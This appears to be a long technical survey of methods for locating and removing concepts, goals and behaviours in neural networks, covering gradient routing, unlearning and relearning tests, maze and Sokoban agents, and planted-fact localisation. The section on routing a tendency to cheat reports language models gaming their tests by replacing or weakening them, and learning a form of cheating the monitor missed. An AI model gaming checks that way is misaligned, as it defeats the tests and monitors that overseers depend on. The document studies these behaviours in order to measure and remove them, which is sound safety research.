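A reader objected that the model had not had an equal chance to recover its performance on the two kinds of text. The repair step used about 4 million tokens of general text, while the virology retraining repeated two documents. The researchers agreed and retrained the model on its original data mixture, which included some virology. Loss then returned almost to its starting value on general text but stayed about 0.1 above it on virology.

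This is a fairer comparison, and it still favours the claim that the region held something specific to virology. But general text makes up most of that mixture, which could explain part of the gap. The remaining effect is also small, since a loss 0.1 higher means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on average. Most of the model's ability to predict virology text either lay outside the region or came back very quickly.

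### Telling lost knowledge from suppressed words

Ablation can make certain words extremely improbable without removing what the model has learned about how to use them. Suppose that ablating part of a bilingual model only lowers the score of every Spanish word by 10. The model's loss on Spanish text will be very high, but adding 10 back to those scores would fully restore its performance.

Shilov and colleagues correct for this by calibrating the model before measuring its loss. They add one adjustable number to the score of each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and choose these numbers to minimise

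loss on target text + 100 × loss on other text.

The large multiplier keeps the correction from harming other text. Each number in the correction is the same in every context, so it can make "célula" more likely overall but can't teach the model where the word belongs. If the loss stays high after calibration, the model has lost more than information about how often each word occurs. Excluding the 20 routed tokens in the virology experiment is a cruder check, because ablation might also suppress related words that nobody routed.

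A few very improbable tokens could still dominate the average loss. Shilov and colleagues therefore also looked at the loss on individual tokens in a model trained to confine biology to a region, and found that it had risen broadly, not just on a few extreme tokens.

Calibration can't detect a model that suppresses biology words only when the subject is biology. The tester has to retrain the model to detect this.

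### Retraining the model on the target

In a relearning test, the tester removes the region, trains the whole network on target text and measures how quickly the lost ability returns. A model that never trained on the target is the useful baseline, because even that model will learn it eventually.

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using SGTM to confine biology to a region. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of unwanted text. They then trained each model on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model.

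| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM, region removed | 350 | 92 million |

The whole Wikipedia dataset contains about 137 million biology tokens. Recovering the biology knowledge took roughly two-thirds of that amount after SGTM and less than a tenth after RMU. This is good evidence that RMU mostly hid the knowledge and that the SGTM model had little of it left outside the region.

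The SGTM model was also slightly worse at general text, which might have slowed its relearning. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched SGTM's. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests some of the knowledge had survived in an easily recoverable form.

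Slow relearning shows that the rest of the network lacks the knowledge, but not that the region ever held it. Shilov and colleagues compared their network's losses with those of ordinary models trained with less compute. With the region removed, the network did only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 99% less compute, but even with the region intact, it only matched one trained with 85% less. Its low score after the removal was therefore partly due to never having learned biology well.

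They got a better balance by enlarging the region to 256 neurons per layer and letting biology text update some shared weights. The saving was then 30% before removal and 88% after, compared with 95% for weak filtering. More biology knowledge remains in this version after removal, but it is better evidence that removing a region can take away knowledge the network had. A tester should therefore always report how well the intact network performs.

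The default version was only partly specific to biology. After removal, the saving was 38% on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. The saving was about 5% on general subjects.

### Measuring leakage

Shilov and colleagues also measured directly how much a network learns outside the region from target texts that the labels missed. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine Spanish to the region. The measurement has three steps:

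1. Train ordinary models on the English text plus different amounts of Spanish, and record their loss on Spanish.
2. Train a model with SGTM, leaving some of the Spanish unlabelled. Remove the region and record the loss on Spanish.
3. Find the amount of Spanish that gives an ordinary model the same loss.

Leakage is then

leakage = Spanish tokens the ordinary model needs / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM training data.

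In one case, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled, and the ablated model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, 0.965/144, or about 0.007. With filtering, leakage would be 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every text that the filter misses.

In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was consistently higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. This trend is encouraging, but it is a weak basis for predicting leakage in models thousands of times larger. The amount of training data also grew with model size, and English and Spanish are easier to separate than biology and medicine.

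The leakage figures also use losses measured without calibration. If removing the region suppressed Spanish words, the figures would understate how much Spanish the models had learned. A relearning test on the same models would show whether the small leakage figures also mean that the models recover Spanish slowly.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by comparing gradient sizes in a bilingual model trained with perfect labels. They applied no masks and divided the size of each gradient by the size of the weights it would change. Spanish text produced larger relative gradients inside the region than outside it, as expected if absorption occurs. But the weights outside the region received gradients of similar size from both languages. They note that an update's size may not capture its effect, because its direction also matters.

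### An agent with two destinations

Cloud and colleagues also used routing to separate two goals. Their agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid containing a DIAMOND square and a GHOST square, and an episode ends when it reaches either one. The designer wants the agent to seek DIAMOND but can only sometimes see which square it reached. The agent can tell in advance which squares the designer can identify.

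The network has two modules, or experts, and a gate that mixes them:

output = Γ × DIAMOND expert + (1 − Γ) × GHOST expert,

where Γ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the current grid. The agent receives the same reward for either square. When the designer can see which one it reached, only the matching expert learns, and the gate learns to favour that expert. Otherwise everything learns normally. After training, the designer sets Γ to 1, which removes the GHOST expert.

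The resulting agent headed for DIAMOND even on grids where the designer couldn't identify either square. With labels for 5% of squares, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. An agent trained with penalties to avoid GHOST avoided it only where the designer could see, and otherwise went to GHOST whenever that square was closer.

The experiment is good evidence that the agent needed the GHOST expert to seek GHOST. It is weaker evidence about where the network represents the GHOST square's position, because both experts receive the whole grid as input. Without the GHOST expert, the agent almost never headed for GHOST, but it didn't learn to avoid it either, since it still walked onto that square when the shortest path to DIAMOND crossed it.

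Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as working out the path to a square, from a disposition to use it. A region may hold the disposition while the capability remains elsewhere. In that case, a relearning test could show the behaviour returning quickly even though training had cleanly separated the dispositions.

### Routing a tendency to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to confine it to a removable part of an 8-billion-parameter language model. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return each solution with the program that tests it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting one of the test's rules, or substituting an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor detected only the first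 of these.

Ward and colleagues froze the original model and added two adapters, which are small sets of new neurons. When the monitor flagged an answer, only the removable adapter learned from it, with its gradient doubled. Both adapters learned from all other answers, including cheating that the monitor missed. The researchers also trained the permanent adapter alone on programming problems that left no opportunity to cheat.

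| Model | Answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Trained with penalties for flagged answers | About 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | About 22% |
| Routed, both adapters active | Up to 38% |
| Routed, removable adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The penalties stopped the detectable cheating, but the model learned to delete the rule instead. The model without routing is the most useful control because it had an adapter of the same size, removed in the same way. The difference between 22% and 1.6% is strong evidence that routing made the removed adapter important for cheating. The model also kept an improvement of about 16 percentage points in solving puzzles honestly.

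The low final rate is weaker evidence for absorption. The model found an easy way to cheat that the monitor flagged, so it hardly explored other ways, and there was little undetected cheating for the adapter to absorb. Ward and colleagues also suggest that once the removable adapter makes cheating likely, further examples of cheating produce only small updates anywhere in the network. They trained a much smaller model on six simple tasks, and in some of these the undetected cheating continued throughout training. Deleting the adapter still reduced this cheating, so a lack of exploration can't be the whole explanation. But in exploratory tests they didn't find the strong separation of gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues reported, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

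The adapter affected more than the original puzzles. On a different set of programming problems, the model with both adapters cheated 39.6% of the time, often by writing the expected answers directly into its solution, a method it could not have practised on the puzzles. Deleting the adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%, slightly below the original model's 11.5%. But when Ward and colleagues changed the format of the problems further, the effect appeared in only one of five versions. The adapter seems to hold a tendency to cheat that extends beyond one trick but still depends on the format of the task.

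They also trained a model with 32 billion parameters on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which contained cheating. After they deleted the adapter, the model never cheated, even when the prompt told it to. Under the same prompt, the model before this training and a model trained only on honest examples each cheated about 30% of the time. If deleting the adapter had only removed what the model had learned about cheating, its rate should have returned to about 30%. The rate of zero suggests the permanent adapter had also learned something that works against cheating. This result comes from one training run per method and 99 tasks.

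Ward and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment that tried to route cheating without labels. In its first version, a researcher took the average difference between a language model's activations on about 20 honest and dishonest solutions, and used this direction to decide which training examples to route. Cheating after removal fell to zero, compared with 32.3% without routing, but a direction separating vampires from werewolves worked just as well.

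The researcher had added ready-made dishonest solutions to speed up training, without adding honest ones from the same source. Almost any meaningful direction could apparently separate the added solutions from the model's own, so the experiment hadn't tested whether the method could detect cheating. With this problem fixed, none of the directions identified cheating accurately enough to use for routing.

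The researcher then used the same kind of direction only to set the starting weights of two adapters, hoping that cheating would collect in one of them. Removing that adapter lowered the rate of cheating from 0.529 to 0.195, a drop of 63%. But when the researcher reversed the direction, the rate after removal was 0.22, a difference of less than one prompt on a test set of 32. Some of the drop may therefore come from removing half of what the model had learned, regardless of which half. The experiment used a model with 4 billion parameters and only 30 training steps. The researcher acknowledges that methods that use labels, such as SGTM, work better.

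### Whether the location survives further training

Developers often continue training a model after testing it, and a concept that was in one region may then spread or move. We have little direct evidence on how often this happens, but the grid agent shows that it can. When Cloud and colleagues replaced its learned gate with a fixed equal mixture of the two experts, the experts began to specialise early in training, but on average the difference between them then faded, so an early test would have given the wrong answer about the finished agent.

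Cloud and colleagues warn that if the region held a disposition, ordinary training after the region is deleted could bring the behaviour back. They suggest either not training the model further or training it only on reliably labelled data. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which even harmless training on unrelated tasks restored knowledge that an unlearning method had suppressed.

A tester can check for this by repeating the same tests on saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

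1. Before further training, fix the region, the test texts, the amount of retraining and the change that would count as a failure.
2. Save checkpoints before and after each stage of training, with a few extra ones early in each stage.
3. At each checkpoint, measure the intact model on target and other text. Then remove the region, calibrate, and measure again.
4. Retrain the ablated copy on the same target text each time, and record the whole recovery curve. Discard the copy afterwards so that the test doesn't affect the real model.
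5. Repeat the removal with random regions of the same size, and the retraining with a filtered model that has had the same further training.

Ward and colleagues did part of this by measuring cheating throughout training with both adapters, with only the permanent one, and with only the removable one.

The filtered model is expensive, but without it the relearning results are hard to interpret. Suppose the forty biology neurons gave these invented results:

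| | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in biology loss when the region is removed | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rise in other loss when the region is removed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Biology tokens needed to relearn | 90 million | 30 million |
| Biology tokens needed by the filtered model | 92 million | 88 million |

The ablation results haven't changed, so the neurons are still necessary. But the rest of the network now relearns biology three times as fast, while the filtered model still learns it at almost the same speed, so the neurons are probably no longer exclusive. If the filtered model's figure had also fallen to 30 million, the likelier explanation would be that further training had made both models faster at learning biology.

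## Locating the goal of a maze-solving agent

The forty biology neurons are an invented example. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for a real concept that helps determine where an agent goes, the position of a piece of cheese in a maze.

The agent is a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. Its input is a small colour picture of the whole maze, and at each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. The only reward was for reaching the cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right.

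When researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still moved competently. In some mazes it went to the cheese, and in others it ignored the cheese and headed for the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. This agent is unusually convenient to test because its goal has two obvious candidates and the cheese is easy to move.

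### When the agent chooses the cheese

In many mazes the routes to the cheese and to the corner share a first stretch and then split. Mini and colleagues call the square where they split the decision square. They recorded 5,239 runs in mazes that had one, leaving out mazes with the cheese in its old training area. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was

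- far from the top-right corner in a straight line,
- many steps from the decision square,
- far from the decision square in a straight line.

The choice therefore depends systematically on the maze, which is why Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals that depend on context. They also conclude that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it, because the straight-line distance from the decision square helps predict the choice even when the number of steps is known. The evidence for this is thinner, since leaving that distance out lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and it correlates at 0.886 with the number of steps. In thirteen networks trained with the cheese in corner areas of different sizes, the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

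### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around, looked at pictures of the channels, and found eleven in which the positive activations moved with it. They chose these channels by how the pictures looked, so a test could still have found that the channels had no effect on the agent's behaviour.

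In the main test, the researchers ran the agent in one maze while replacing the eleven channels' activations with those from a second maze, and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The gap is good evidence that the channels influence the agent through the cheese's position. The 40% is harder to interpret because even a perfect swap wouldn't always change the move. A new cheese position often calls for the same first move, and the agent sometimes ignores real cheese. It would help to know how often the move changes when someone puts the real cheese in the new position. If that were 45%, the channels would account for nearly all of the effect of the cheese's position on the move. If it were 80%, they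 would account for about half.

The 11% shows that the channels also affect behaviour through something else, such as the layout of the walls. A second version of the test, on 30 mazes, compared the channels with eleven random ones by measuring the average change in the agent's action probabilities over every free square.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
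|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese moved, but 70% of that effect (0.88 out of 1.26) was present even when the cheese hadn't moved. Mini and colleagues admit that this difference is smaller than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese. They suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly influence actions in general, and that the average doesn't distinguish many trivial changes from a few decisive ones. The procedure also drew a separate source maze for each channel, so the eleven channels may have carried eleven different cheese positions in the random condition. That would make the swap less effective than one using a consistent position.

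### Redirecting the agent by hand

The study's best-known result uses only one of these channels, number 55. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in it to +5.5 and let the rest of the network compute as usual. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation.

To measure this, they took the cheese out of the maze and aimed the edit at each square in turn. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n correct moves along the shortest route from the start to that square, the score is

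path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

The score is the geometric mean of the probability per move, so near and distant squares can be compared fairly. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695, with each activation set to +1.0. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

The difference between 0.647 and 0.695 compounds over a route. If every move on a ten-step route had the average probability, the agent would walk straight to the target 1.3% of the time with the first edit and 2.6% with the second. These percentages exclude runs in which the agent takes a wrong turn and comes back, but they show why a score of 0.65 doesn't mean that the agent arrives 65% of the time.

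The agent was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner. The unedited agent was also less likely to visit those squares, and the edit raised the chance of reaching a square at every distance from the route. Mini and colleagues tuned the size of each edit to redirect the agent as well as possible, then compared the results with the unedited network but not with equally well-tuned edits to random channels. Results with attention heads by Wang and Veitch show why the missing comparison matters, although editing one number allows much less tuning than Wang and Veitch's edits did.

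### Judging the five claims

| Claim about the eleven channels | Verdict | Tests that are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Yes, by eye | A measured error rate on new mazes |
| Sufficient | Partly | The same swap compared with moving the real cheese |
| Necessary | Unknown | Removing all eleven, and random sets of eleven |
| Exclusive | Probably not | Swapping the other 117 channels; retraining after removal |
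| Specific | Partly | Finding out what causes the 11% |

The largest gap is the lack of a removal test. Early in the project, one of the researchers zeroed channel 55 alone and, judging by eye over dozens of mazes, saw cheese-seeking weaken slightly but reliably. That doesn't show what would happen if all eleven channels were removed.

The closest experiment in the paper uses a "cheese vector". Mini and colleagues ran the network at the start of a maze with and without the cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They then subtracted this difference at every step as the agent moved. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square. Often the agent behaved exactly as it did when the cheese was hidden, but in a few mazes it didn't. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two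 squares of its original position, so the vector seems to depend on where the cheese is and not on the walls. Because the vector covers all 128 channels, the experiment shows that the agent needs something in this layer to find the cheese, but not whether it is in the eleven channels.

Real cheese attracts the agent more than the edits do, which is evidence that the edited channels are not the only place where the network represents the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find. This is likely, but the edits themselves could account for part of the gap. Raising one activation per channel only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces, and a 16 × 16 grid can only approximately match the squares of a 25 × 25 maze.

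Swapping natural activations would avoid this problem. The later layers receive information only through these 128 channels, so a tester could run the network on two mazes that differ only in where the cheese is, and copy the activations of either the eleven channels or the other 117 from one run to the other. If copying the 117 also redirected the agent, those channels would contain the cheese's position in a form the network can use. If neither swap worked alone but copying all 128 did, the two groups would depend on each other.

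### How distributed the representation is

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent's goal representations are redundant and distributed. The evidence for redundancy is stronger, since eleven channels visibly carry the same position and editing just one of them often redirects the agent. But all eleven channels are in the same layer, so the goal could be located in that layer even if it isn't confined to channel 55.

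Later work with a related network suggests that the cheese can be detected in almost any layer. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained a maze agent whose layers multiply two linear filters together, which makes the weights easier to analyse. They fitted linear probes to detect cheese at one position. The probes on the main stream of activations had F1 scores of at least 99.88% from the first convolution to the last residual block (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and 100% is perfect). This is unsurprising because the cheese is visible in the input and each block adds to the stream instead of replacing it. Detecting the cheese in a layer is therefore no reason to single out that layer.

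The probes may also be less specific to position than they appear. Oozeer and colleagues trained them on 2,000 mazes with cheese at the chosen position and 2,000 mazes with no cheese. A detector that responded to cheese *anywhere* would do equally well on this data. A fair test of position also needs mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

Oozeer and colleagues then broke one probe down into separate patterns across the channels. The largest accounted for 30% of the probe's variance, and it took 16 to account for 90%. This fits a distributed representation, but it describes the probe and not necessarily what the agent uses. They tested redundancy more directly by removing the entire last convolutional layer. The agent could still solve mazes, although it took more steps, but they tested it on only 20 mazes.

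### Three things that "the goal" can mean

When someone claims to have found an agent's goal, they may mean where its target is, which target it pursues, or what makes it pursue that target. A crude model of the maze agent separates them. Suppose the network gives each possible move the score

score = w_cheese × (progress towards the cheese) + w_corner × (progress towards the corner)

and usually takes the move with the highest score. The cheese's position determines which moves count as progress towards it. The two weights, which may differ from maze to maze, determine which target wins. The mechanism that computes progress and turns it into movement is what makes the agent pursue anything at all. Without that mechanism, the network could represent the cheese's position perfectly and never go there.

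The eleven channels carry the cheese's position, which the swaps tested and the hand-made edits changed. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze with the cheese near the corner, the agent went to the new position. When the cheese in that maze was far from the corner, the agent usually ignored it and went to the corner, much as it does with real cheese. So the agent apparently still used the same rule to choose between the targets, but with the copied position as input.

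The *size* of the activations may also control how strongly the cheese attracts the agent. If so, an edit of +5.5 would change the strength of the attraction as well as the position. The cheese vector offers a partial check. Adding it instead of subtracting it should strengthen the signal the cheese produces, but this didn't change the probability of moving towards the cheese. That is easier to explain if the signal encodes where the cheese is, though the signal's effect could also have been at its maximum already.

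Mini and colleagues did influence the choice of target with another vector, the "top-right vector". This is the difference in activations between a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right corner and the same maze without one. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. But subtracting the top-right vector didn't make the agent avoid the corner. Like the cheese vector, it is applied to the whole layer, so it can steer the choice without showing where the network makes it.

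To locate the choice between the cheese and the corner, a tester could keep the cheese in the same position and vary which target the agent pursues. Mini and colleagues show a suitable pair of mazes. The straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner are the same in both, but in one maze the walls make the walk to the cheese much longer, and the agent is far less likely to go for it. A tester could collect many such pairs and copy the activations of candidate regions between the two mazes in each pair. If copying a region's activations could switch the agent's target in either direction, and did so in mazes with different walls, that region would be a good candidate for the location of the choice.

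### A channel for going up

A follow-up project on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, looked for the choice in the last convolutional layer. It compared two mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. The activity of channel 121 differed a great deal between the two mazes and was high when the way to the cheese led up.

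In mazes like those used in training, high activity in channel 121 at the decision square meant that the cheese was almost certainly up, and the agent went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, high activity still made the agent go up about 95% of the time, usually away from the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent found the cheese 40% of the time normally and 52% of the time with the channel zeroed.

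The author suggests that goal misgeneralisation may be located in channels like this one. The experiment shows that the channel makes the agent go up. But going up is seldom useful when the cheese is at the bottom right, so weakening *any* signal to go up should help there, whichever target the signal served. If the channel favoured the corner over the cheese, rather than simply signalling "go up", zeroing it should also help in mazes where both lie upwards along different routes.

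Zeroing the 16 channels that seemed most important for that pair of mazes changed much of the agent's behaviour, but it still went to the cheese in the maze the author shows. The author points out that zeroing is a poor way to remove some of these channels because they never come near zero in normal use (one ranges from about 20 to 55).

### Measuring which target an agent prefers

A tester needs to define an agent's choice of target before looking for it inside the network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, define it from behaviour. They trained 108 maze agents to seek objects such as a red cross or a black diamond, training most of them on one object and then another. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

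They gave every object a score for each agent, on the assumption that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, so this is good evidence that "how much this agent prefers red crosses" is a real variable and not just a convenient description. A tester could look for this variable in the network by checking whether an intervention changes an object's score without affecting the network's information about where the object is.

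Brown and Young also found that a preference learned in the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the new target lacked the preferred feature. An agent that now seeks red crosses may therefore still be somewhat attracted to black diamonds. A tester who used only mazes with red crosses would miss this attraction, and might conclude that a region held the agent's whole goal when it held only the part learned most recently. Each agent came from a single training run, although the large number of combinations partly makes up for this.

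For example, the training of the grid agent that has DIAMOND and GHOST experts separates preferences of this kind but leaves both squares' positions available to the whole network.

### The Sokoban agent

The most detailed account of how an agent pursues its targets comes from a different game, Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, carries their activity over from one move to the next, and runs through the layers three times before each move.

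Researchers inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that hold the agent's plan. Each of these "path channels" is a map of the level. In a channel for moving right, high activity on a square means that the agent will later push a box right from that square. The other 37 channels consist of eight that mostly mark the targets' positions, eight that hold the next move, and 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

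They tested the division by erasing what a channel had carried over from earlier steps while letting the network recompute what it could from the current picture.

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The cheese-tracking channels never had a removal test of this kind. This one includes a comparison of equal size, and it shows that the path channels store information the agent needs from one step to the next. It is weaker evidence about the other 37 channels, because a channel that the network recomputes at every step loses almost nothing in this test.

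In a second test, Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels to change the agent's next move and recorded how often this worked over 10,000 moves. Editing the channels for the next move succeeded 98.9% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the channels that hold the plan for the boxes' movements and 53.2% for those that hold the plan for the agent's own. The last figure is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Behaviour is easier to control from regions closer to the output, so a tester who ranked regions by how often edits succeeded would put the next-move channels first, even though they hold no long-term plan.

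The study also partly explains what makes the agent pursue a target, mainly in terms of its weights. Some weights start short stretches of path next to boxes and targets. Others extend these stretches one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. When two paths compete, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. When the researchers cut the connections between the two competing channels in a level with two equally good routes, both plans stayed active.

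The researchers also strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4. The agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, could then solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same types of weights in four more networks trained from different starting points.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The evidence that it builds and revises plans is strong. But this agent had only ever learned one goal, so the study can't show where a network would choose between rival goals, which is what makes the maze agent interesting. The path channels also encode *how* the agent will reach its target, so someone could rewrite the whole plan without changing what the agent will plan for on the next level.

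### Why language models are harder

Researchers in the maze studies could list the candidate goals because they had built the environment. Brown and Young had 24 objects, which gave them 276 pairs to test. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, whose goal might be to answer correctly, to please the user, to finish quickly, or to do something that has no name. It is also hard to tell from the model's behaviour which goal it has, since one answer can serve several goals.

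Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, avoided part of the problem by giving a language model its goal. They described a grid, using one token per square, to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and told it to reach the goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. Its behaviour therefore seemed to depend on the task rather than on accidental features of the layout.

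Even here, the list of candidate goals was incomplete, because the model also tended to move toward keys, which the prompt had never made a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Its wrong moves were rare, with an average accuracy of 97.2%, but 75% of them took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Testing only grids without keys would not have revealed this tendency.

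Arghal and colleagues then trained probes on the model's activations to recover a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. This information was encoded non-linearly. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the recovered maps. After the model had reasoned in writing about its move, its activations held less information about the layout and more about the next action.

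In terms of the five claims, these results show that the goal's position is readable. The probes are non-linear, so control tasks matter more than they would for linear probes. The change during reasoning is a complication the maze agent didn't have. A claim about location now has to include a time as well as a place, because a region that carries the goal's position before the model reasons might carry only the next move afterwards.

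The position of an assigned goal is still only the first of the three meanings. To separate it from the choice of target, a tester could give the model grids with two marked squares, A and B, and an instruction to reach one of them:

| What differs between the two prompts | What the swap tests |
|---|---|
| The position of A, with "go to A" in both | Where the target is |
| "Go to A" or "go to B", on the same grid | Which target the model pursues |

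The tester would copy a candidate region between the prompts in each row, then repeat the swap on new grids. If the region carries the instruction, the swap should redirect the model to B wherever B is. If it carries a position, the model should go to where the target was in the other prompt. The failed transfers in Quirke's tests of attention heads suggest that the first result may be hard to get.

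This would locate a goal stated in the prompt. A goal that the model acquired in training and that no prompt mentions would be more worrying. The tester has no second value to copy in for such a goal, and may not know that it exists. Behaviour is a limited guide, as Arghal and colleagues point out, because an agent may fail to reach a goal only because it lacks the ability, and a model with an unwanted goal might behave well when that serves the goal. Experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour alone, but only under assumptions that Arghal and colleagues consider unlikely to hold for language models, such as that the agent pursues the goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments.

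The practical alternative is to test for a particular unwanted behaviour. The clearest example so far is the removable adapter that Ward and colleagues trained. They could measure its effect on cheating because they had defined cheating in advance and could check every answer for it.

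## Calibrating the tests and setting a standard of evidence

A test of location is easiest to judge on a network whose builder already knows where the concept is. Researchers have made such networks by training a fact into weights they chose, and by compiling or training a known procedure into a transformer. How well a test finds the planted fact or procedure gives a rough idea of how far to trust it on other networks.

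### Finding a planted sentence

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The language models they tested had finished training on older data. For each sentence they took a fresh copy of a model and followed these steps:

1. Choose 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons at random, across all layers.
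2. Train only the weights through which those neurons write to the residual stream, until the model reproduces the sentence almost perfectly.
3. Use a localisation method to select a fixed share of the neurons in each layer.
4. Calculate the recall, which is the share of the trained neurons that the method selected.

They compared five methods. Three score each neuron separately, using its activation, its gradients or the effect of zeroing it. The other two, which come from research on pruning, train a switch for every neuron at the same time and favour solutions that reproduce the sentence with few neurons switched on.

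All five methods did far better than random selection. The best was a pruning method called Hard Concrete. When 0.1% of a model's neurons held the sentence and the method could select 0.5% of all neurons, it found more than 80% of the neurons that held the sentence in three of the four models. Random selection would find about 0.5% of them.

Even with a recall of 80%, most of the neurons the method selects are wrong. In a layer of 6,400 neurons, as in GPT-2 XL, it would select 32 neurons and find about five of the six or so that held the sentence. The other 27 would be false positives. The method is useful for narrowing a search, but its selection is a poor basis for claiming that these 32 neurons hold the sentence.

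Chang and colleagues also tried the methods on text that models had memorised during ordinary training, such as addresses, poems and Bible verses. Nobody knows where a model stores these, so they switched off the selected neurons and measured the fall in the share of tokens the model got right. These are the results for a model with 6.9 billion parameters after switching off 0.5% of its neurons:

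| Method | Fall on the target text (points) | Fall on other memorised texts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming (also from pruning) | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The methods ranked in much the same order on the target text as on the planted sentences, which is some evidence that planted answers test a relevant skill. But the planted test does not measure damage to other texts. For example, erasing one address in GPT-2 XL often damaged other addresses, and Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method had selected the wrong neurons or the model stores related texts in shared neurons.

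The results also suggest that memorised text is spread over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, switching off about 300 neurons across 47 layers erased more of the target than switching off the same number in any single layer except the first, where doing so damaged everything else as well.

### Why planted answers may be easier to find

Recall was higher when Chang and colleagues trained 0.1% of the neurons than when they trained 1%. They suggest that the sentence was more concentrated in the smaller set and therefore easier to find. Ordinary training does not force a network to concentrate a fact like this.

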